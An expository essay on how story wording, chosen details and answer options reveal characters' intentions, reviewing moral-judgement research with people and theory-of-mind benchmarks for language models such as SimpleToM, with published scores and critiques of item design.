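When a vignette reads "Mara put salt in Tom's coffee. That morning Tom had got the job she wanted," hardly any reader will doubt that Mara did it on purpose. If the second sentence is instead "The salt and the sugar stood in identical jars," hardly any reader will doubt that it was a mistake. Neither version contains a word for a mental state or a loaded verb. The second sentence in each is partly real evidence, since identical jars do make mistakes more likely. But the writer has also chosen that detail from the thousands in a real kitchen. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant, so readers ask why the writer mentioned the jars, and the obvious reason is that Mara confused them.

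Removing every such detail does not make a sentence neutral. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, asked people whether bare sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and "She broke the vase" described a deliberate act or an accident. Each sentence could describe either. She proposed that people at first take every action to be intentional and need time to think of an accident. To test this, she gave half her participants 2.4 seconds to answer, by Eisenkoeck's account, and the others 5 seconds. For sentences about things that usually happen by accident, the hurried group answered "on purpose" 22% of the time and the other group 15%.

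The evidence for that default is mixed. Eisenkoeck ran the experiment online with 294 people and also found a difference, 32% against 27%. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow, in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012), found that time pressure made people no more likely to choose the intentional reading, and that people were quicker and more consistent with unintentional actions. Rosset herself noted that English speakers tend to mark an accident, with a phrase like "by mistake" or with the passive voice, so a plain "She broke the vase" may suggest a purpose because the writer didn't add "accidentally". But wording can't fully explain the leaning, since Moore and Pope found a similar one in 2014 without using sentences. Their participants watched a film of a finger going down on a key, and were told that sometimes the person pressed it and sometimes a hidden pulley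 pulled the finger down. The pulley moved the finger every time, but people said "intentional" in 64% of trials.

In Rosset's data, people who had the full 5 seconds judged sentences like "He ripped the piece of paper" to be on purpose 69% of the time and sentences like "She broke the vase" 15% of the time, though both have a person as the subject of an active verb. Rosset picked the sentences to differ in this way, so a large gap is expected, but it is much larger than the 7-point effect of hurrying and more useful to anyone writing test items. Readers know that people usually rip paper on purpose and break vases by accident. A model with the same knowledge could answer many cue-free items correctly by going with what usually happens, unless the test also includes unusual cases.

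### The question and the answer options

The question that follows a story can also reveal an intention. "Why did Mara put salt in Tom's coffee?" implies that she had a reason, while "How did salt get into Tom's coffee?" does not. In Anscombe's account, intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone can reject that question by answering "I didn't know I was doing that," but a model that has to pick from a list of motives can't, and it can infer from the list that there was a motive.

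Rosset's second study shows that answer options can change how people interpret an action. When she only asked people to describe the actions, and so did not remind them that an accident was possible, they gave significantly more intentional readings, even for the broken vase. A question that ends "on purpose or by accident?" should have the opposite effect, because it reminds the reader of that possibility. Options can also echo the story, as "mistakenly believed" did in Nick's case. Some are so implausible that a model could reject them without reading the story, which is one reason to measure its score on the options alone.

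### One movement under several descriptions

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) suggests that a writer can't remove all these cues and be left with only the plain facts. She observed that one action has many descriptions, and that a person may know what he is doing under one of them but not under another. For example, a man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. He then saws the plank intentionally, but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank.

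The philosopher Donald Davidson developed the point with everyday examples. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with several descriptions. In "Agency" (1971), he imagined deliberately spilling what he thinks is tea but is actually coffee. Spilling the coffee is his action, though he doesn't do it intentionally. If somebody jogs his hand, the spilling isn't his action at all. Alvin Goldman objected in 1970 that such cases involve several acts, not one act with several descriptions. The dispute makes little difference here, because on either view the writer has to choose which act or description to report.

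If Mara mistook the salt for sugar, she is in much the same position as the man who thought he had tea. She meant to put a spoonful from that jar into that cup, but she did not mean to put salt in the coffee, even though the two descriptions fit the same act. So we can't answer "Did Mara act intentionally?" until we know which description is meant. A model that distinguishes between them may be marked wrong on an item that asks only whether "it" was intentional.

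In a 1968 lecture, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle described two boys who each contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at an accomplice. They would look the same in a photograph, and on what Ryle called the thinnest description they do the same thing. A writer describing the second boy must decide whether to include the signal, as in "he winked", or report only the movement, as in "his eyelid contracted".

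The same goes for the spoon. Here are Mara's two possible mornings at five levels, from bare movement to stated intention.

| Level | She is out to spoil the coffee | She has taken the salt for sugar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare movement | Mara's hand tipped a spoon over the cup. White grains fell into the coffee. | Mara's hand tipped a spoon over the cup. White grains fell into the coffee. |
| 2. Grammar | Mara put salt in Tom's coffee. | Salt went into Tom's coffee. |
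| 3. Loaded verb | Mara doctored Tom's coffee with salt. | Mara muddled the jars, and salt went into Tom's coffee. |
| 4. Stated belief | Mara knew that the jar held salt when she took a spoonful for Tom's coffee. | Mara thought that the jar held sugar when she took a spoonful for Tom's coffee. |
| 5. Stated intention | Mara put salt in Tom's coffee on purpose, to spoil it. | Mara put salt in Tom's coffee by mistake. She meant to sweeten it. |

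The levels are ordered by how openly the wording refers to Mara's mind, which doesn't quite match how much it reveals about her intention. For example, "doctored" is harder to explain innocently than "knew that the jar held salt". At the second level, both sentences are true of both mornings, so the grammar can sway readers, but those who distrust it learn nothing from it.

At the first level the two columns are identical, because the movement was the same on both mornings. Nobody could tell from those two sentences which morning it was, and a model that had to choose would presumably guess sugar, since people usually put sugar in coffee. To make the item answerable without using wording from further down the table, the writer has to add behaviour, for instance that Mara had just tipped a spoonful from the same jar into her own cup, taken a sip and pulled a face.

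## Do models still infer mental states when the words for them are removed?

Readers can infer Mara's mistake from the face she pulls, without any word for what she thinks. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can make this kind of inference. Its stories concern what a character knows rather than what she intends, but what she knows limits what she can intend. Someone who doesn't know that a jar holds salt can't be trying to salt the coffee.

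### Stories without "see", "notice" or "believe"

Each of the 1,147 stories has two sentences. The first gives a fact that the main character has no way of knowing, and the second describes what that character does. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and takes it to the cashier. The story doesn't mention that Mary hasn't noticed the mould. Readers work that out because they know nobody can see into a can of Pringles.

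Older tests often state what a character perceives or misses, with phrases such as "Noor sees" or "Mei does not notice". Gu and colleagues argue that a model can answer those items by matching key words, so they banned words for perceiving and thinking. Four language models wrote 3,600 stories about ten kinds of everyday situation, such as buying second-hand goods with hidden faults. Three annotators checked each story, and only those that all three approved went into the test.

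Three questions follow each story. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? Given that she paid, was that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. The 21 models ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-5, the newest.

| Model | What the character knows (%) | What she will do (%) | Whether it was reasonable (%) |
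|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The leading models were almost always right about what the character knew, so they don't need a cue word in the story to answer that question. Gu and colleagues call this question explicit and the other two applied. The models did much worse on the applied questions. Llama-3.1-405B judged the character's behaviour wrongly nine times out of ten, although it nearly always recognised that the character didn't know the crucial fact. When people answered the questions for 50 of the stories, their accuracy stayed fairly steady across all three kinds.

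The high scores on knowledge need some caution because the main character never knows the crucial fact, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Gu and colleagues defend this choice because when a character knows the truth, a model can answer correctly from the facts alone. That is a good reason to include characters who don't know, but not to leave out characters who do. A version in which Mary picks up mouldy strawberries in a clear plastic tub would detect a model that always answers "no", just as the thrown marker detects an infant who always helps.

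Some of the smaller models may well have been biased towards answering "no". Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on knowledge, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, and the smaller model is unlikely to have understood the characters better.

The stories also do not always follow the rule about wording. The instructions to the models that wrote them banned the word "hidden", but one story describes a venomous snake "hidden" inside a toolbox, which suggests that the neighbour doesn't know about the snake. The next sentence reads "Emily's neighbor sees her carrying the heavy-duty toolbox", where "sees" is harmless because it applies to the toolbox and not the snake. The annotators' four questions covered whether the fact was surprising, whether the character could have noticed it, and whether the two possible actions made sense, but not which words the story used.

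### From knowing to predicting

The word "aware" in the knowledge question prompts the model to consider what Mary knows. To answer the behaviour question, which lacks that cue, the model has to infer that her knowledge matters. Gu and colleagues tested the cue's effect by leaving the knowledge question and the model's own answer in the prompt for the later questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On judgement, Claude-3.5-Sonnet reached 84.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2% and Llama-3.1-405B 25.8%.

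Telling the models to think step by step helped less. In the toolbox story, GPT-4o reasoned that the box contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When the prompt also told the models to think about what each person was or wasn't aware of, three leading models scored between 87% and 93% on behaviour and between 78% and 87% on judgement. In effect, this added back the kind of word the stories had left out. The models could work out what a character knew, but often only when something in the prompt brought it up.

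The answer options may also have contributed. Mary's wrong option, "report the moldy chips", repeats the story's most striking word, "moldy", while the right one, "pay for the chips", omits it. A model that matches words will choose wrongly here, but correctly in the story of Nick and the painting. This could help explain why GPT-3.5 scored 7.6%, far below chance.

The word "reasonable" causes a different problem, because it can mean that Mary's choice made sense given what she knew or that it was a good idea given the mould. Gu and colleagues tried other phrasings, such as asking whether she was wrong to pay, and three leading models never scored above 30%. But none of the phrasings made clear which sense was meant, so the low scores on judgement are weaker evidence than the low scores on behaviour that models fail to apply knowledge.

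In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) subtracted a model's accuracy on applied questions from its accuracy on explicit ones to measure the gap between them. They tested three fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20B, and found gaps of 21.0 to 71.9 points on the SimpleToM stories. Llama was right about what the character knew 99.4% of the time and about what she would do 28.9% of the time. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model. The scoring may explain the difference, since Saxena and colleagues took whichever answer the model gave the higher probability instead of having it write one.

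The gap was at most 8.5 points on OpenToM. It reversed on DynToM, which follows characters whose mental states change from scene to scene, with Qwen scoring 7.3 points higher on the applied questions. These benchmarks don't ask matching questions about the same short story, so their results are only roughly comparable to SimpleToM's. Still, the size of the gap on SimpleToM probably depends on its stories and answer options as well as on the models.

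Saxena and colleagues also tried to close the gap. A reminder of what the character knew raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Briefly training a small set of added parameters on an answered question before each test question raised it to only 37.1%, and combining this training with the reminder raised it to 69.7%. Putting an answered question in the prompt raised accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. Because the character is always unaware, an answered example may just teach the model which kind of option is correct.

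Stating the mental states doesn't always help much. When the researchers gave the models a table of every character's mental states on DynToM, overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss. The models had trouble reasoning about how the states changed, even when they didn't have to infer them. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger models would show the same pattern.

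### Replies without any words

In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) removed words from the characters' replies instead of the narration. They wrote 50 everyday situations in which one person speaks and the other responds in one of four ways: an indirect remark, silence (shown as three dots), an emoji, or a movement described in brackets. In one situation, A is looking for someone to help with a house move at the weekend. B answers that his legs hurt in the spoken version and gives no answer in the silent version. The model chooses the best of five interpretations.

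| | Spoken reply | Reply without words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Llama, 70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| o3 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, 72B | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| People | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

The other models in the comparison were GPT-4.1-mini and nine open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 0.67 for movements, 0.51 for emojis and 0.45 for silence. That order makes sense, because a movement in brackets can convey a lot. For example, when A demands ten pages of a report every day, B "points to the broken laptop", which gives his reason for refusing.

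Eo and Lim told the models to assume that both people "faithfully engage in the conversation". They added this instruction to rule out the possibility that B is merely tired or distracted, but it also reveals that B's silence is meant as a reply. When they removed it, all four models they retested did worse. The published scores therefore show how well models interpret a silence they have been told is deliberate, which an assistant in an ordinary conversation isn't told.

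The answer options also help the model. In the correct option for the silence about the house move, B is "indirectly rejecting A's request by deliberately remaining silent". Only one other option mentions an intention, and in that one B is agreeing. Since the question asks for the "underlying intent", a model could discard the three options that mention no intention without considering the silence. It could then choose between the remaining two by relying on the fact that people who don't answer a request usually mean no.

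The human baseline comes from six undergraduates of four nationalities, who did the task under the same conditions and agreed with one another fairly well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Six people are enough to show that most items have an answer readers can find, but too few to show how readily people in general take a silence as a refusal, which may well differ between cultures.

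### Missing words or unclear items?

If a model scores lower when words for mental states are removed, it may have relied on those words, or the item may no longer have one clear answer. People's scores help separate these explanations, because people should also do worse on an item that has become ambiguous. In Eo and Lim's test, people lost 8 points, while GPT-4o lost 36 and o3 lost 23. If the human loss roughly measures ambiguity, 28 points of GPT-4o's loss and 15 of o3's need another explanation.

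The models' mistakes complicate this. Eo and Lim sorted the errors of GPT-4o, Llama-70B and Qwen-32B, and found that in more than half, the model had chosen a vague description, such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." That description is true, but the answer key marks it wrong because it leaves out what B meant. Eo and Lim concede that literal readings are "not inherently incorrect". The models got the intention itself wrong in only about 11% to 23% of the errors. If that range holds for GPT-4o, it misread B's intention in roughly 6% to 12% of the replies without words. In most of its other errors, it chose an option that didn't describe an intention.

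Much of the ambiguity may therefore lie in what counts as the best description, more than in what B meant. Worked examples in the prompt improved the larger models' scores, as we would expect if it had been unclear to the models what sort of answer the researchers wanted. But the students managed without examples, and most of the models managed when B spoke. The most likely explanation is that these models interpreted a silence or an emoji as a way of saying something less readily than people did.

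The fall is poor evidence that models rely on words that state an intention, because neither version of the reply has any. "My legs hurt" gives a reason for refusing without stating a refusal. Replacing it with three dots removes that evidence, so even a model that inferred intentions perfectly well from the evidence it had could do worse.

The reminders in SimpleToM allow a cleaner comparison because they add only material about awareness and leave the story, question and options unchanged. GPT-4o's 33-point gain in predicting behaviour therefore can't come from a clearer story. The people who answered the same questions did well without a reminder, which also counts against ambiguity. For predicting behaviour, the evidence favours the first explanation, that the models depended on having the mental state mentioned.

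### Hidden roles in a word game

Neither of these tests requires a model to track what several people are trying to do over time. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in *Inferring Latent Intentions* with a party game for language models. Five of the six players get the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, gets a related one, such as "apple". Each player describes their word in a sentence without lying or repeating an earlier clue, and then everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. The others win if they vote out the spy, and the spy wins by surviving until only two players remain or three votes in a row are tied.

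The researchers call the ability they study attributional natural language inference. Ordinary natural language inference means deciding whether one statement follows from another. In the attributional kind, the player first guesses the hidden intention that best explains what somebody said, then reasons from that guess. Quan and colleagues compared three kinds of player. The simplest went straight from the clues to a description or a vote. The second first guessed everyone's role, including its own. The third did the same with the help of a theorem prover, software that checks whether a conclusion follows logically. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral-Medium were each tested as all three kinds of player.

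In a tournament between the three kinds of player, the simplest won 9.58% of its games as the spy, the second 13.75% and the third 17.08%, which matches 23, 33 and 41 wins in 240 games each. The difference between the second and third is small enough to be chance. The comparison also favours the stronger players because spies never faced their own kind, so the simplest spies never met the simplest opponents and the spies with the theorem prover never met opponents who had one.

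The low figures do show that the other players were good at finding the spy. If everyone voted at random and ties never decided a game, the spy would be among the last two players a third of the time.

Finding the spy probably doesn't involve reading an intention, though. Players see only their own word, so at the start even the spy doesn't know who the spy is. The others have to infer which of two words someone was given, and that isn't a goal any player is pursuing. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the game reduces intention to telling two related words apart. One advantage of the game is that no narrator explains the clues, so players must rely on what the others say. But no version of the game states the roles, so it can't show how much performance would drop if such a statement were removed.

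### Are reasoning models more reliable?

The scores in the first table are weak evidence that reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, which work through a problem at length before answering, did best on SimpleToM overall, but GPT-5 and o1 also reason and scored lower than Claude-3.5-Sonnet on behaviour. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested the question more directly, using GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. All of them did almost perfectly on classic false-belief stories. On 14 new questions, based on Tomer Ullman's small alterations to such stories, Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models better at finding answers already within their reach, but doesn't give them a new way of understanding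 minds.

Every model failed on two of the alterations. One made a container transparent, and the other placed an object on top of something instead of inside it. In one example of the second, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is away. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

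De Haan and colleagues suggest that such items require a mental picture of the room. Claude's remark fits a simpler explanation, that it recognised a famous plot and gave the famous answer. The item may also be ambiguous, since Adu could glance at the chest first, and human scores would help to settle that. Even so, SimpleToM lacks cases like these, where a character can find out the truth but the story doesn't say so, and here the models answered as if he couldn't.

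More reasoning can even strengthen that habit. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and others collected in 2025 on a reworded set of stories about moved objects. As the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% when the character was mistaken about where the object was. When the character was right, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. If all its wrong answers about characters who were right treated them as mistaken, its discrimination between the two groups was 0.28 at both settings. A test with only mistaken characters would have shown a gain of 37 points. The model o1 didn't follow this pattern. As its effort rose, it improved on the characters who were right and stayed about level on the others.

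In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on three benchmarks and found no general advantage for reasoning. The reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on ToMBench, did worse on ToMATO, and had mixed results on HiToM. HiToM includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, and about even deeper nesting. On this benchmark, o3's score dropped from 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at its highest.

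Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation causes models to make mistakes on social questions, but their response limit may explain part of the effect. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is somewhat over 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so some of those answers may have been cut off.

Their results from removing HiToM's answer options are harder to dismiss. When the models answered freely, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691 and that of the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.481 to 0.629, while the version without reasoning fell from 0.557 to 0.510. The reasoning models had been searching the options for one they could justify instead of working out the answer. A free-response version of Eo and Lim's test might therefore give quite different scores. A model that picks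 the vague description from a list could still reply that B doesn't want to help if asked what his silence meant.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model that any of these studies identifies by version, so current models may do considerably better on all of these tests.

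## How do moral-judgement studies with people convey intention?

Psychologists who study moral judgement use a story much like the one about Mara and the salt. Grace and a friend are visiting a chemical plant, and Grace puts some white powder in her friend's coffee. The powder is either sugar or poison, and Grace believes either that it is sugar or that it is poison. Combining the two beliefs with the two outcomes gives four versions of the story, in what is called a belief-by-outcome design. Later studies commonly credit it to Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*. Young and colleagues asked whether a crime is based on the harm an act causes or on the belief that it will cause harm.

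*Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* (Kronbichler, Stelzig-Schöler and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 32 healthy men and 23 men with schizophrenia or a related disorder read 24 such stories. Each man read only one version of each story and rated the act from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). The table gives the four versions of Grace's story, each with the healthy men's average rating for all stories of that type.

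| Version | What Grace believes and what happens | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | Grace believes the powder is sugar. It is sugar, and her friend is fine. | 6.2 |
| Accidental harm | Grace believes the powder is sugar. It is poison, and her friend dies. | 4.4 |
| Attempted harm | Grace believes the powder is poison. It is sugar, and her friend is fine. | 2.2 |
| Intentional harm | Grace believes the powder is poison. It is poison, and her friend dies. | 1.2 |

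A harmful belief lowered the rating by 3.6 points on average, and a harmful outcome lowered it by 1.4.

The design measures how people weigh an intention they know about against an outcome, so it helps that the story states what Grace believes. If the story left her belief out, a reader who condemned her after the friend's death might be giving the death a lot of weight, or might have decided that she meant to poison her friend. Stating the belief makes the second explanation much less likely and lets researchers change the outcome while the belief stays the same.

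The same feature limits what the results show about reading minds. Kronbichler and colleagues found no significant difference between the patients and the healthy men, although earlier research broadly agrees that people with schizophrenia have difficulty working out what others think. These stories stated what the characters believed, so the patients didn't have to work it out. They could evidently use a stated belief in a moral judgement, but the results don't show how well they would have inferred it. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in autism in *Mental states*, a review of when people take mental states into account. Autistic people often judge by outcomes, but they can judge by intention much as other people do when the information about it is very prominent.

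### Three degrees of explicitness

Some studies state the intention. White, Norenzayan and Schaller (2020), in *How strongly do moral character inferences predict forecasts of the future?*, wanted their readers to form a range of opinions about the characters. In one story, set at a crowded party, Mike either "turned and intentionally struck Alex in the face" or tripped, fell forward and "accidentally struck" him. The accident would be clear without the word "accidentally", because people rarely trip on purpose. The word "intentionally" matters more, because a man who turns round in a crowd and strikes somebody may just be clumsy.

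Other studies state a character's belief and let readers infer the intention. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* (Patil and Trémolière, 2021) uses a story in which Matilda walks past a neighbour's swimming pool as a child is about to dive into the shallow end. Because of a label on the side of the pool, she believes he is diving safely into the deep end. She says nothing, and he breaks his neck. The story doesn't mention what Matilda wants or intends, but if she expects a safe dive, she can't be letting him get hurt on purpose.

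A harmful belief leaves a person's intention less clear. If Matilda thinks that the water is shallow and walks on, she may want the child to get hurt, or she may simply not care, like the man who goes on pumping poisoned water. Patil and Trémolière avoid this problem by calling the factor they vary "belief", whereas Kronbichler and colleagues call it "intention".

The third degree looks like a test of inference. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) used 64 everyday stories written in French for Belgian participants. In one, Steve puts a box of tins on a top shelf while Nathan works just below. The next sentence says either that Steve thinks the shelf will break under the weight or that he thinks it will not. According to Leloup and colleagues, the character's intention "could be inferred" from his belief and action.

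But the text still states what Steve thinks. The reader only has to infer from "thinks that the shelf will break" and "puts the box on it" that he means to hurt Nathan. That may be an easier inference than the one about Matilda, because Steve acts and she only keeps quiet. Without the sentence about what Steve thinks, the harmful and harmless versions are identical until the shelf holds or breaks, so that sentence contains all the story's information about his intention.

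Leloup and colleagues describe the intentions in their stories as largely unambiguous, and suggest testing whether people rely on intention as heavily when they have to infer it from what somebody does.

An earlier brain-imaging experiment shows that leaving the belief out is not enough to create such a test. In *An fMRI Investigation of Spontaneous Mental State Inference for Moral Judgment* (2009), Young and Saxe had 14 students read stories that stated no beliefs. In one, a daycare worker serves meat to the children. The next sentence gave either a fact that mattered to the children, such as that the meat was unsafe to eat, or one that didn't, such as that it came from the local market. The right temporoparietal junction, which is active when people think about others' beliefs, responded more strongly to the facts that mattered, whether they were good or bad.

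Young and Saxe conclude that readers wonder about a character's beliefs without being prompted. Their evidence is indirect, since they infer a thought from activity in a brain region, and they mention that readers may have been thinking about the victim's mind instead. The evidence also cannot show that anyone inferred the belief correctly, because nothing the worker did indicated whether he knew the meat was bad. As with Mara's spoon, a story that omits the belief has to include behaviour that indicates it.

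### How much intention and outcome count

In the first of the two Belgian experiments, 37 students had four seconds after each story to give the character 0 to 6 punishment tokens. They gave an average of 3.80 tokens when he meant harm and 0.89 when he didn't. The average was 2.92 when somebody got hurt and 1.77 when nobody did.

Intention and outcome both have very large effects. Partial eta squared, a common measure of effect size, is the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors have been set aside. It was 0.87 for intention and 0.79 for outcome. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.76 and 0.65 for 57 teenage boys, 35 of whom lived in institutions. Because each figure sets the other factors aside, the two can add up to more than 1 and can make intention and outcome look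 almost equally important. Comparing each factor's share of the total variation shows the difference between them better.

| Question and order of information | Share due to intention | Share due to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, outcome told last | 69% | 14% |
| Punishment, intention told last | 76% | 8% |
| Punishment, asked before wrongness | 54% | 21% |
| Punishment, asked after wrongness | 74% | 9% |
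| Wrongness, asked before punishment | 77% | 8% |
| Wrongness, asked after punishment | 75% | 8% |

The first two rows come from the first experiment and the rest from a second one with 62 students. Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments had produced similar figures, with 83% for intention and 3% for outcome on wrongness, and 68% for intention and 20% for outcome on punishment.

Participants gave more weight to whatever came last in the story. They gave attempted harm 3.02 tokens when the harmless outcome came last and 3.31 when the harmful intention did. For accidental harm, the ratings were 1.50 with the outcome last and 1.32 with the innocent intention last, a difference that could be due to chance. The order of the questions had a larger effect. Students who rated deserved punishment for accidents before considering wrongness gave 2.36 out of 6, while those who had already rated wrongness in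 other stories gave 1.59 for the same accidents. Rating wrongness first had apparently got the second group into the habit of attending to intention.

These percentages measure how people use a belief that the narrator has told them, not how well they read intentions. The same holds when researchers give such vignettes to language models.

### What made children attend to intention

Research on children varied how a story conveys intention much more than research on adults did, largely because of a dispute over an experiment by Jean Piaget. In his best-known pair of stories, from 1932, one boy opens a door and breaks 15 cups that he couldn't have known were behind it. Another boy breaks one cup while reaching for jam when his mother is out. Piaget asked children which boy was naughtier. Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin (2018) recount in *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming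 Sociomoral Judgments* that younger children tended to pick the boy who broke 15 cups, and that children didn't put intention first until they were 8 to 10.

The two stories differ in too many ways to support the conclusion that young children ignore intentions. The better-behaved boy does 15 times the damage, so a child who noticed both the intention and the damage still had to choose between them. Neither boy means to break anything, so the stories contrast an innocent errand with a forbidden one. A child might also assume that a boy who breaks 15 cups was careless. Hilton and Kuhlmeier (2019), in *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation*, point out that research has typically failed to separate carelessness from unavoidable accidents. Piaget also always gave the intention first and the damage last, so the children may have judged by what they had just heard.

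Sharon Nelson varied motive and outcome independently in experiments published in 1980. In her stories, a boy throws a ball to another boy, either to play with him or because he is angry with him, and the other boy either catches it or gets hit on the head. Some children only heard the story. Others also saw drawings, and in one set a cartoon attached to the thrower's head showed what he was trying to do. Even three-year-olds could take the motive into account. Because the cartoon shows what the boy intends, it has the same function as the words "on purpose", so replacing words with pictures doesn't necessarily remove an intent cue. Order mattered here too, since according to Hilton and Kuhlmeier the three-year-olds tended to base their judgement on the first bad thing in the story, whether it was a motive or a result.

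Melanie Killen and others used a harder story in 2011. Someone tidying a room throws out a bag, unaware that it contains another person's snack. She means to throw away the bag but not the snack, like the man who doesn't know that he is sawing Smith's plank. To see that she is innocent, a child has to understand that she doesn't know what is in the bag. Children did not reliably judge such cases as adults do until they were past five. In *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children*, Ochoa, Rodini and Moses found that five-year-olds with a better understanding of false beliefs credited well-meaning but mistaken characters with better intentions. Some children who condemn an accident may therefore care about intentions but misjudge what the person intended.

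Some children who condemn accidental harm may be condemning carelessness. In a 2009 study by Gavin Nobes and others, three-year-olds rated careless characters who caused harm as if they had acted on purpose. In 2016 Nobes and others repeated an older experiment that had found young children judging by outcomes. They got the same result when they asked the original kind of question, "is it okay for Anne to hit an animal?" When they asked whether Anne was good, bad or just okay, the children were more likely to take her intention into account. The first question doesn't mention that Anne hit the animal by accident, and a child could easily take it as asking whether hitting animals is allowed.

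Acting the scene out may also help. Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin showed children aged three and four a puppet struggling to open a box with a toy in it. A second puppet tried to help and a third jumped on the lid, and either could fail. In two experiments with 195 children, both age groups called the puppet with the better intention nicer and chose the other puppet for punishment, whatever the outcome.

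Hilton and Kuhlmeier explain results like this by arguing that a live scene offers cues to intention, such as a "whoops" or a surprised face. A spoken story makes a child hold an unseen intention in memory while a vivid outcome competes with it. That is plausible, but the helper puppet also said "Open!" and the hinderer said "Close!", lines that Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin included to highlight the intentions. Their study had no comparison group that heard the same story told only in words, so we can't say how much the acting itself contributed.

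### Reading an intention back from the outcome

Adults' views of what somebody did intentionally also depend on the outcome. In 2003 Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a programme to make money, knowing that it will also harm the environment and saying he doesn't care about that. Most people (82%) said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Philosophers and psychologists call this asymmetry the side-effect effect.

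As with the poisoned water, people can call the harm intentional without thinking he was trying to cause it. Knobe's result is therefore clear evidence that a bad outcome changes how people answer "Did he do it intentionally?", but weaker evidence that it changes what they think he was trying to do.

Kupfer and colleagues describe other cases of "backwards inference", from an outcome to a state of mind. In a 2019 study by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, people who read about a more severe harm judged the person who caused it more negligent. They also wanted a heavier punishment, even when the researchers controlled for that judgement. Information about character can have a similar effect. In a 1992 experiment by Mark Alicke, people read about a speeding driver who caused an accident. They thought him more reckless or selfish if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying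 to hide an anniversary present, although his driving and the damage were the same.

Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, tested a bolder idea, that people assume by default that whatever happened was meant to happen. This would be a form of teleological thinking, the tendency to explain things by a purpose, as when somebody says that germs exist to cause disease. They used Grace's coffee and a similar story about jellyfish. In the first experiment, students read a text meant to encourage teleological thinking. It had the opposite effect, and those who also had time to reflect made fewer judgements based on outcomes. If the idea were right, the text should have changed how often students identified the character's intention correctly, but it didn't.

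In the second experiment, people who were more inclined to teleological explanations judged accidental harm somewhat more harshly (the inclination had a correlation of −0.25 with how permissible they found the harm). It was not linked to their judgements of attempted harm or to any of the punishment ratings. Davenport and Coley conclude that teleological thinking is unlikely to strongly influence judgements based on outcome.

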